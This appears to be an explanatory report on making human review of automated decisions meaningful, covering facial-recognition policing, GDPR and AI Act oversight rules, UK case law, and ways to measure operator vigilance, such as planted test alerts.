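Requiring both officers to agree would prevent some mistaken stops, but officers would also miss some wanted people. In London, it would have put three of the eight correct stops at risk. A force looking for somebody who poses an immediate danger may decide that this risk is too high. It could then let the supervisor order an identity check when only one officer answers "same". The force should name the people covered by this exception before the cameras go on.

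## Write rules that make human review count

A police force that adopts the two-officer procedure voluntarily can drop it as soon as it runs short of staff. A law can make review compulsory, and some laws do require a person's involvement as a safeguard. But others regulate only fully automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid them by adding an operator, even one who never changes a decision.

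### A person who takes the decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's main law on personal data, regulates decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, listed three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

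Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and nobody looks at the application. If the bank relies on one of the exceptions, the applicant can demand that an employee look at it. The bank could leave the applicant worse off by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal, because it could then argue that the decision no longer rests *solely* on software and that the applicant has no such right.

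Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This reading of Article 22 is sensible but hard to enforce, because an applicant can't see whether the employee spent ten minutes or two seconds on the file.

The GDPR doesn't govern police investigations, which fall under a separate EU directive. Article 22 therefore matters more to banks, employers and welfare offices than to an officer watching for alerts.

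### When a score counts as the decision

The 2023 case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

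The CJEU held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

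Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about what banks do with the score. The follow rate can therefore help decide whether the law applies. Suppose 200 of a bank's applicants have low scores and it refuses 196 of them. That looks like "almost all", but loan officers who read every file might have refused 190 of the same people without seeing a score. The judgment doesn't explain how to separate reliance from agreement or give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. To show that its staff decide for themselves, a bank would need better evidence than its refusal rate, such as decisions staff recorded before seeing the score.

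The ruling also affects who has to provide human intervention. If the score counts as the decision, the duty falls on the credit agency. Its staff can correct a wrong entry or check the calculation, but they may know nothing about the loan. An applicant who has an accurate score but has just found a better-paid job needs to talk to somebody at the bank.

### Oversight as a duty in the EU's AI Act

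The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing, hiring, credit and welfare. *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

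Awareness is a weak standard, since telling Skitka's participants to verify every instruction made no significant difference. A supplier might argue that a paragraph in the manual makes operators aware, and the provision doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether operators defer less. A regulator could reply that oversight has to be effective, and that the paragraph doesn't ensure this.

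Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't include time, though "support" could cover it. The European Union amended the Act in 2026, so employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer can therefore meet that duty by running a course, even if some of its reviewers don't understand it.

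Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in public places. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the person operating the system. Neither passage expressly requires the office to hide the first person's answer from the second, who could copy it.

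The two-person rule also has a broad exception. It doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove it in the settings where a wrong match may lead to a stop or detention. They may have a reason to, since the rule can also let wanted people go, but a law could limit the exception to people who pose an immediate danger. The other oversight requirements would still apply.

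None of these oversight requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as facial recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs an existing product in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before the two-person rule applies.

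### "Meaningful" involvement in British law

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* writes the requirement for more than a token gesture into statute. It counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A bank can no longer take its decisions outside the rules by having an employee confirm every refusal without reading it.

The same Act relaxes those rules. Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality* explains that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and permits automated decisions with safeguards, unless they involve especially sensitive data. For a significant decision, the organisation must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

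Under the Act, someone whom a welfare office's software refuses help can ask for a human review. Someone refused by a caseworker who read their file and then followed a score can't use that provision, though they may have an ordinary right of appeal. This difference is reasonable if the caseworker considered the file properly. If not, the applicant has to show that the review wasn't meaningful, but only the office knows how long the review took and what the caseworker saw. A rule could require the office to record both and to prove that its reviews are meaningful.

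Ministers can also make regulations that define when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could use this power to require that reviewers have access to the whole file and enough time to read it. They could also declare a quick look at the score sufficient, which would allow token reviews again.

### The law on police discretion

English courts have considered police facial recognition mainly through the right to private life. Any interference with that right must be "in accordance with the law", which for a discretionary power means that published rules must prevent arbitrary use. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) quote a test from an earlier case, under which a power fails if its scope is in practice "dependent on the will of those who apply it".

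In 2020, Edward Bridges won his appeal against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. One category on the list was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The policies set no criteria for choosing locations. But the court considered the effect on Bridges negligible, because he wasn't on the list and nobody stopped him.

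The Bridges judgment also covered public bodies' duty to consider equality. The force had argued that an officer always checks a match before anyone acts on it. The judges didn't accept this in place of finding out whether the software was biased, and noted that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. Their reasoning applies well beyond facial recognition, since an office can't know what its reviewers need to catch until it has tested the tool.

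Fussey and colleagues argue that the court overlooked adjudication, the step where officers judge an alert. Rules about watchlists and camera sites don't govern what officers do once an alert appears. A force could meet both of the court's main objections and still settle every disagreement in the control room by stopping the person, as officers did in London. Fussey and colleagues are right about where discretion remains, but this doesn't mean the court made a legal mistake, because nobody had stopped Bridges and his case didn't depend on an officer's judgement of an alert.

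### The 2026 ruling on London's policy

The next major case did involve a mistaken stop. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He proved his identity with a photograph of his passport on his phone. The Metropolitan Police introduced a new policy that September. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged it in November, and in December the force agreed to pay Thompson to settle the claim about the old policy. The High Court dismissed the challenge to the new policy on 21 April 2026.

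The argument was mainly about where officers could put the cameras. The policy allows officers to use them at hotspots, to protect events or important infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local police area. The claimants' expert calculated that hotspots and the routes to them covered 85% of London, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The police calculated that officers could physically place cameras in hotspots covering only 7.6% of the city.

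Holgate and Farbey refused to admit the expert's reports because the size of the area couldn't show whether officers chose sites on a whim. They held that a broad power can be lawful if rules constrain how officers use it. They found that the policy's limits were enough when taken together, because it restricted the purposes, watchlists and locations, and required a senior officer to decide that each deployment was proportionate.

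The reasoning about arbitrariness is persuasive, but rules that prevent arbitrary decisions don't necessarily limit how widely a system is used or make its decisions accurate. Across 130 deployments under the new policy, the average watchlist had 15,537 entries, more than six times as many as the longest list Fussey observed in the trials. The police accepted that people in some categories, including those wanted by the courts, need no connection with the area where the cameras are. The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether the technology was worth using, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

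Adjudication is one of them. The policy states that an alert must not automatically lead officers to approach someone and is not enough on its own for an arrest, search or detention. But it also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to adjudication and an assessment of risk. This could mean that the expectation begins only after an officer has judged the match credible, or that officers should approach the person unless they find a reason not to. The second reading would turn the presumption to intervene into official policy. The passages the judges quoted don't state how sure an officer must be.

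Figures in the judgment suggest that how officers apply this expectation matters. Between January and 10 October 2025, the system produced 12 false alerts. Officers had no contact with the person in four of those cases, so they engaged with the person in the other eight. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says that trained officers review every alert before acting and that none of the false alerts led to an arrest. Twelve cases are too few to estimate how well officers spot errors, but they show that reviewing every alert doesn't stop every mistaken approach.

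There is a good argument for the expectation, because alerts have become far more reliable since the trials. From January to early September 2024, only 2.1% were false, and an officer who knows this has good reason to speak to the person. The officer's behavior when the match looks doubtful is then what matters. A short question and an apology would have harmed Thompson much less than a threat of arrest.

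The earlier cases that Holgate and Farbey discuss suggest how a court might examine adjudication. In 2010, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British stop and search power that officers could use on a hunch. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld a different power, partly because each authorization covered a defined area for a limited time and officers had to tell people why they were stopped. A future claimant could ask for similar limits on stops that follow an alert, including a standard for how credible the match must be.

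Parliament may set those limits first. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's 4 November response to a public consultation, promises a statute with specific powers and obligations for authorized users of these technologies, and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. Its introduction commits the government to "appropriate safeguards and oversight" but doesn't define adequate human review. The statute could set the standard for review itself or leave it to the new body. A standard set by the body would be easier to update but would give ministers and officials more discretion over the safeguard.

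### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that all three approaches rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

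He also argues that these policies can do harm. A government that wants to use a questionable risk score can answer its critics by promising that a judge will make the final decision. Nobody has shown that judges catch the score's errors, but the promise can still legitimize a tool that the government might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For a bail tool, a court might have to show in an experiment that judges make better decisions with the score than without it. Most current rules require the court only to state that judges remain free to disagree with the score.

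People sometimes do catch errors, as the child welfare workers in Allegheny County and the better bail judges did, so Green's conclusion doesn't hold for every office. These cases are still compatible with his proposal, because those offices could submit their results as evidence. Most of the bail judges did not catch errors, so it would be unwise to assume that an untested office resembles the successful ones.

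In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion, that oversight should be designed on the assumption that they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He also separates people who help make a decision from those who correct it afterwards, since the two roles call for different improvements. His proposal makes human oversight part of a larger system of checks, which is closer to Green's position than to a simple defence of keeping a person in the loop.

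A stronger reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. The burglary defendant who missed two hearings because he was in hospital needs someone who will listen to him and can act on what he says. A court could satisfy Green's demand for evidence on average accuracy and still give defendants no chance to be heard. Rules should therefore protect the right to be heard as a separate requirement, without treating it as proof that errors will be caught.

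Democratic approval is the less certain part of Green's proposal. It would make officials defend a tool in public, but voters can approve a system that treats a minority badly. The Metropolitan Police report that about 80% of Londoners support live facial recognition, but that figure doesn't show whether officers can recognize a wrong match. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is valuable even where ministers or a regulator make the final decision.

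### Who takes the blame

A weak review can also harm the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the equipment's design had helped to cause them.

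The officer who chased the wrong man across Leicester Square was in a similar position. He made the final decision, but other people had chosen the threshold and supplied a radio that didn't work. A rule that makes "the human" responsible for every stop would put the blame on him and give his managers little reason to fix the threshold or the radio.

Blame should depend on what each person could control. An officer who has a minute to compare two plainly different faces but orders a stop without looking is at fault. The London policy already assigns different duties to different ranks, and it gives the tactical commander absolute discretion to suspend or end a deployment. If officers repeatedly have too little time to compare faces, that commander should share responsibility for the mistaken stops. The supplier should answer for faults in the software, and the senior officer who approves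 a site or watchlist should answer for that choice.

The SCHUFA ruling divides responsibility similarly, because a credit agency can't avoid its duties by pointing out that a bank makes the final decision. Rules for public agencies could also prevent the addition of a reviewer from releasing anyone else from responsibility.

### Five tests for a rule

Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people may approve a computer's decision while "not having the time, context or skills" to judge the case. Rule-writers can require that reviewers have all three, that they have the power to act, and that somebody checks whether their work helps. The table compares phrases that allow a token review with conditions that an assessor can verify.

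| Test | Phrase that allows a token review | Condition an assessor can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "A person makes the final decision" | The reviewer can change or pause the decision, and overriding takes no more paperwork than agreeing |
| Information | "The reviewer considers the output" | The reviewer sees the underlying file, has evidence the system didn't use, and can hear from the person affected |
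| Time | "The reviewer takes due care" | The office sets a maximum caseload from measured review times and delays cases when it reaches the limit |
| Competence | "Staff receive training" | Each reviewer passes a test on cases with known answers, including this system's typical errors |
| Effect on outcomes | "A person reviews every case" | The office shows that reviews correct more harm than they cause |

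Urgent decisions may need different conditions. A police officer can't hear from a pedestrian before deciding whether to approach, so the rule should require the officer to listen at the start of the encounter and end the encounter promptly if the match is wrong. A caseworker usually has time to hear from a family before stopping its benefits, so convenience alone shouldn't justify a rule that lets the caseworker skip this step.

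The last test is the hardest to write because a count of changed decisions can mislead. Suppose a benefits system recommends refusing 1,000 claims and is wrong about 40. Reviewers reverse 10 of the wrong refusals, but also 10 of the 960 correct ones. They have changed 20 decisions, but there are still 40 errors. The reviews may still be worthwhile if wrongly refusing a claim does more harm than wrongly paying one, but the office has to make that judgement openly. It should report corrections and new mistakes separately, and use test cases or independent second reviews to estimate errors that nobody has reported.

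A rule also needs a consequence for offices that fail to meet it. One option is to treat their decisions as solely automated, so that the people affected get the notice, the right to contest and the proper human review that the law requires for such decisions. An office that couldn't provide these would have to stop using the tool for those decisions.

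## Check what operators do once a system is in use

An office can show that its reviews correct more harm than they cause only if it keeps records of them, and some offices keep very few. Police in Scotland held almost no data on how they used *retrospective facial recognition*, according to an official review reported by Computer Weekly. This technique searches a database for a face from an earlier image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. With so little data, nobody can tell whether officers check matches carefully.

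### What to record

For each output, the office should record who reviewed it, how long the review took, what the operator decided and why, and what happened next. It also needs to know which group the affected person belongs to, so that it can compare groups. Someone should recheck a random sample of the outputs that operators dismissed.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
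| Follow rate for each operator | One operator acts on far more alerts than colleagues do | Which of them is right |
| Follow rate for each group | Operators act more readily against some people | Whether the alerts about each group were equally good |
| Time per review | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether a long review was a careful one |
| Reasons given | Stock phrases, or evidence from outside the system | Whether the reason came before the decision |
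| Outcomes after action | Mistaken stops, refusals or arrests | What would have happened without the action |
| Sample of dismissed alerts | Correct alerts that operators rejected | The identity of someone who has walked away |

A force can fairly compare how often two officers act on alerts only if both see similar alerts, which it can arrange by assigning alerts at random. The comparison is also unreliable if each officer has seen few alerts. With only 20 each, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as that between acting on 18 and acting on 15.

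Comparisons between groups need a sensible benchmark. South Wales officers can photograph someone with a phone and check the face against a database. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those the officers chose to check but about 7% of the population, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The gap needs explaining, but officers may make most of these checks in places where minorities make up more than 7% of the population. The results of the checks would help explain the gap. If 10% of checks on white people identified someone the police wanted, and only 5% of checks on minorities did, officers would probably be checking minorities on weaker grounds.

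Review times are most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be thorough. A caseworker who completes 300 reviews in a seven-hour shift has spent an average of at most 84 seconds on each, which isn't enough to read a 30-page file. A recorded time of ten minutes proves much less, since the caseworker may have left the file open while doing something else.

Outcomes exist only where somebody acted on an alert, and the sample of dismissed alerts partly fills that gap. Suppose officers dismiss 400 alerts in a year, and an experienced examiner reviews 50 of them and judges that 5 were probably correct. That suggests officers wrongly dismissed about 10%, or 40 alerts, although with a sample of 50 the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The examiner can compare only images, because the people are no longer there. Sampling also requires the force to keep images of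 people it rightly left alone, so it should draw the sample the same day and delete the rest.

### Clerks who almost never changed the category

In 2014, Polish job centres began to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. A clerk asked each person questions, and software combined the answers with facts such as age, sex and education. People in the third category, whom the system rated hardest to place in a job, could get very little help. The clerk could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks did so in fewer than 1 case in 100.

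Clerks followed the software's results more than 99% of the time, which may have been rubber-stamping. They had little time, some worried about how their supervisors would react, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were. But clerks who were free to disagree might also have accepted most of the results, particularly since the software worked partly from answers they had written down themselves. And a clerk who foresaw a bad result could have changed the category by recording an answer differently, which would not have counted as an override.

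A job centre could choose between these readings by asking clerks, in a random sample of cases, to write down their own choice of category before seeing the computer's. The invented figures below describe two offices with the same follow rate.

| Per 1,000 cases | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's first choice differs from the computer's | 150 | 8 |
| Clerk changes the category | 6 | 6 |
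| Clerk gives way to the computer | 144 (96% of disagreements) | 2 (25% of disagreements) |
| Follow rate | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Clerks in office A nearly always defer to the computer, while clerks in office B rarely need to. Even in office A, an assessor would have to find out whether the clerks' first choices were better than the computer's. Poland never settled this question. Its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 over the legal basis for collecting the data, and the government abolished it in 2019.

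### Matches that officers took for evidence

Retrospective facial recognition searches in Britain involve at least two people. An operator searches the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, and the software lists the most similar faces. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the operator verifies a match and passes it to the investigating officer. That officer should treat it as *intelligence*, which can guide an investigation but doesn't establish who committed the crime.

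The size of the database explains why. Suppose only one stranger in a million looks as much like the person in the picture as the best match does. A database of 16.5 million would still contain about 16 such strangers. Even if the culprit is also in the database, only one of about 17 equally good candidates is the right one. A second officer agreeing that the faces look alike doesn't improve those odds much. The investigator needs a different kind of evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

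Police chiefs had relied on these human checks to make up for a known defect in the software. In National Physical Laboratory tests reported by DIGIT, a technology news site, searches at one setting returned a wrong person 5.5% of the time for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* includes a statement in which the National Police Chiefs' Council responded that established training and practices protected the public from this bias. The Council also supported an inspection.

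Careful reviewers can reduce the number of wrong leads without changing the ratio between racial groups. Suppose that the police run 100,000 searches for Black people and 100,000 for white people, none of whom are in the database, and that operators wrongly accept 10% of false candidates from either group. At those error rates, the software returns a false candidate in 5,500 searches for Black people and 40 for white people. The operators pass on 550 and 4, which is the same ratio. To pass on only 4 for Black people as well, they would have to accept fewer than one in 1,000 of that group's false candidates.

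In its inspection report of 11 November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, found that some investigators didn't know that matches were "intelligence rather than evidence" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Some did not always make enough other enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, which made a reliable match less likely.

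These failings need different remedies. A short course can teach an investigator what a match means, but it may do little for one who knows the rule and still skips the enquiries. Pete Fussey, who observed the London trials, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the report gives examples of investigators who took the computer's suggestions at face value.

The finding about "some investigators" doesn't show how common over-reliance is, but even a low rate would matter because police run so many searches. They ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them (about 215,600) returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. If investigators acted too hastily after one in 1,000 of the searches that returned a possible match, they would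 do so more than 200 times a year. The 74% doesn't measure accuracy, because a possible match can be the wrong person. CaraComp adds that police did not always log their use of the technology, so inspectors could have missed cases of over-reliance that left no record.

In audits of five police forces, published in August 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found similar weaknesses in how forces prepare their staff. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* lists training, senior oversight and staff's understanding of their roles among the areas that needed improvement. The forces accepted all 107 of the ICO's recommendations at least in part. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was better for live than for retrospective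 facial recognition.

An audit of this type can show that a force trains its operators, but not that they catch errors. The ICO (2025) found that trained staff oversaw the technology in South Wales and Gwent, and it gave the forces' procedures a high level of assurance. It explained that its audits cover governance and the use of personal information and do not assess the technology in detail. A force could therefore get a good result even if its operators accepted nearly every false match.

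### Two arrests in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill (2020) reconstructed what followed in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. An examiner at the Michigan State Police used a blurry still from the shop's video to search a photograph database, and the software returned Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. The examiner's report to the Detroit police stated in bold capitals that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

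The detectives could then have checked where Williams had been. He had posted a video online that day while driving home from work, and Hill writes that it could have served as his alibi. Instead they showed six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same shop video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him on his front lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still next to his face, and the detectives could see that it showed somebody else.

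Two people and a computer had identified Williams, but not independently, because all three identifications came from comparing his licence photograph with the same poor video. A line-up after a face search is especially weak evidence, because the software has already picked out the person who looks most like the culprit. A witness who remembers the thief's face well may therefore choose an innocent lookalike.

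The same police force made a similar mistake in 2023, which Hill described in *Eight Months Pregnant and Arrested After False Facial Recognition Match*. A detective investigating a carjacking ran an image from a petrol station's video through facial recognition software, which returned an eight-year-old police photograph of Porcha Woodruff. The victim then picked that photograph from a set of six. Officers arrested Woodruff at home when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours. The detective could have asked the victim whether the carjacker was pregnant, or looked at the more recent photograph on Woodruff's driving licence. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

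Both arrests would appear in follow rates only as matches that officers acted on. A force that wants to find such cases before an arrest should require investigators to record what they checked besides the face, and have a supervisor read the entry before anyone applies for a warrant. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

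### When nearly every alert is right

The figures for live facial recognition look very different. The Metropolitan Police reported 2,077 alerts for 2024–25, and POST reports that 2,067 were correct. In the 2016–2019 trials, most of the matches officers checked were wrong. The force then ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures, and reported one false alert. The table also includes a trial in Western Australia and one by London's rail police, which *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes. The Croydon arrest figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

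| Where | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | about 3 million | 962 | 10 | about 3 |
| Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | 173 | 1 | about 2 |
| London rail trial | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | about 2 |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 122 | 9 | 6.5 |

False alerts were equally rare in Croydon and on the railway, but the police made 173 arrests in Croydon and none on the railway. If each Croydon arrest followed a separate correct alert, fewer than 1% of alerts there were wrong. On the railway, most alerts may have been wrong. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police in Western Australia calculated their error rate.

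Critics also object that the police produce these figures themselves. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the Metropolitan Police announced the Croydon result without releasing the full evaluation, so outsiders couldn't verify it. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, said that police in England and Wales were "really just marking their own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The objection matters most for alerts that nobody followed up, because whoever produces the figures has to decide how to count them.

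Even if the figures are only roughly right, an officer should act on nearly every alert. Suppose three officers each receive the 2,077 alerts. The first accepts them all without looking at the faces. The second compares the faces well, and dismisses 9 of the 10 false alerts and 21 (1%) of the correct ones. The third dismisses 30 alerts at random.

| | Accepts everything | Compares the faces well | Dismisses 30 at random |
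|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | 100% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| False alerts accepted | 10 | 1 | about 10 |
| Correct alerts dismissed | 0 | 21 | about 30 |

The follow rates barely differ. Two of them are identical, although one officer caught almost every error and the other caught none. A high follow rate may therefore be what the force should want, but it doesn't measure vigilance. The careful officer also makes more mistakes in total than the one who never looks, 22 against 10, though only one of the 22 is accepting a false alert.

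Vigilance matters most when something goes wrong. A technician might load the wrong threshold, or a new camera might take poor pictures after dark. If false alerts rose from one in 200 to one in three, an officer who was used to accepting every alert would stop many innocent people before anyone noticed.

False alerts in live use are too rare to measure officers' vigilance precisely. Metropolitan Police officers engaged with the person after 8 of the 12 false alerts in the 2026 High Court judgment, or 67%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. Some officers may also have doubted the match and approached the person to check. South Wales Police has even less data because it reports no false alerts for several years, according to Computer Weekly.

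Better published records would help over time. The government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, which covers the Welsh port of Holyhead, counts incorrect alerts and the interventions that followed them in separate columns. With enough deployments, anyone could calculate how often officers act on wrong alerts. So far there is little data. Over three days in November, the cameras scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. That result is consistent with a true false-alert rate as high as one in 680 faces, much worse than the Home Office's worst-case figure of one in 6,000.

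### How to measure vigilance with planted alerts

A force that has too few real errors can plant false alerts, each showing the officer two similar faces that the force knows belong to different people. If officers accept 12 of 60 planted alerts, the estimated acceptance rate is 20%. The standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 60, or about 5.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 10% to 30%.

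The width of that interval limits what the force can conclude. If the force had decided beforehand that officers should accept no more than 10% of false alerts, the estimate would be twice that limit, but the test wouldn't quite rule out a rate of 10%, because the lower end of the interval is 9.9%. Running four times as many tests would halve the interval's width. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% after a training course, the force would need about 200 tests before the course and 200 after it.

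The estimate describes the group, and some officers may do far better than others. If ten officers take six tests each, one who accepts none of the six could still have a true acceptance rate of almost 40%. A force shouldn't discipline or reward anybody on the basis of six tests. It would also need separate sets of perhaps 60 tests each for Black, Asian and white faces to find out whether officers check matches less carefully for some groups. This matters especially if the software makes more mistakes with those groups' faces.

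The number of tests can also change the behaviour they measure. Sixty tests over a year with 2,077 real alerts would raise the share of false alerts from 0.5% to 3.3%, so officers would still see mostly correct ones. Twenty tests a day, as in the redesigned procedure for watchlist alerts, would keep officers much more watchful. The results would then describe officers who know they are tested often, and a force that stopped testing could not assume they would stay as careful.

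Realistic tests of whether officers reject false alerts are hard to make. A real false alert shows two people who look so alike that the facial recognition software confused them, whereas an officer will easily reject a pair chosen at random. The Home Office's worst-case figure is one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with 10,000 images on the watchlist, or one in 60 million comparisons. A thousand volunteers make only about 500,000 different pairs, so the force would need around 11,000 volunteers to expect one pair similar enough to trigger an alert.

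The force could recruit siblings instead, since the system matched Shaun Thompson to his brother. It could also ask people from past false alerts for permission to use their pictures, or edit volunteers' photographs to make them look more alike. Each method may produce pairs that are easier or harder to tell apart than real ones, so the force should compare the results with what happens after real false alerts. If officers accepted 20% of the test matches but approached people after 8 of 12 real false alerts, the tests may have been too easy, officers may have recognized them as tests, or officers may often approach people despite their doubts.

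### Keep real people out of the tests

No test may lead officers to stop a real person. Warning the control room isn't enough to prevent this, because officers in the London trials sometimes radioed a description while colleagues were still comparing the faces. The software should hold back the message to the street team until the officer comparing the faces has recorded an answer, then reveal the test and cancel the message. The pictures should show only volunteers who have agreed to this use. A description sent to the street team by accident could still lead them to the wrong person if someone nearby could be mistaken for a volunteer.

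If a real alert arrives during a test, the system should drop the test at once, even though this wastes the test, because a ten-second delay may be enough to lose someone dangerous. These precautions mean that planted alerts measure only what happens in the control room. To test the street team, a force could hold an exercise on closed premises with volunteers who have agreed to be stopped, but officers who know they are in an exercise may behave better than usual.

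Retrospective searches allow more time but carry a different danger. If a supervisor plants a volunteer's face among the candidates in a real investigation, a detective might question the volunteer's neighbours, or lose a day on a false lead while the culprit destroys evidence. An invented case is safer. The supervisor should end it as soon as the operator accepts or rejects the match, and make sure no trace of it stays in police files.

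Other offices face the same limits. A benefits agency can put invented claims into a caseworker's queue if the payment system ignores the decisions, but reviewing each one delays help for a family that is waiting for money. A hospital can mix old scans with known diagnoses into a practice session. A court can't put an invented defendant in front of a judge, so it would have to use anonymous past cases outside the courtroom, where judges know that their decisions won't send anyone to jail.

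Testing operators with planted alerts requires little secrecy. Managers can tell staff that tests take place, how often, and what happens to the results, without telling them which alerts are tests. They should also publish the number of planted alerts separately. If 60 tests were included in the ordinary statistics, the Metropolitan Police would appear to have had 70 false alerts in 2024–25 instead of 10.

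The force should not choose the pairs and mark the answers alone, because it could make its officers look vigilant by picking faces that plainly differ. An outside body could hold the test images and publish the results. The independent watchdog that the government promised in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) would be a natural choice if Parliament gives it access to control rooms.
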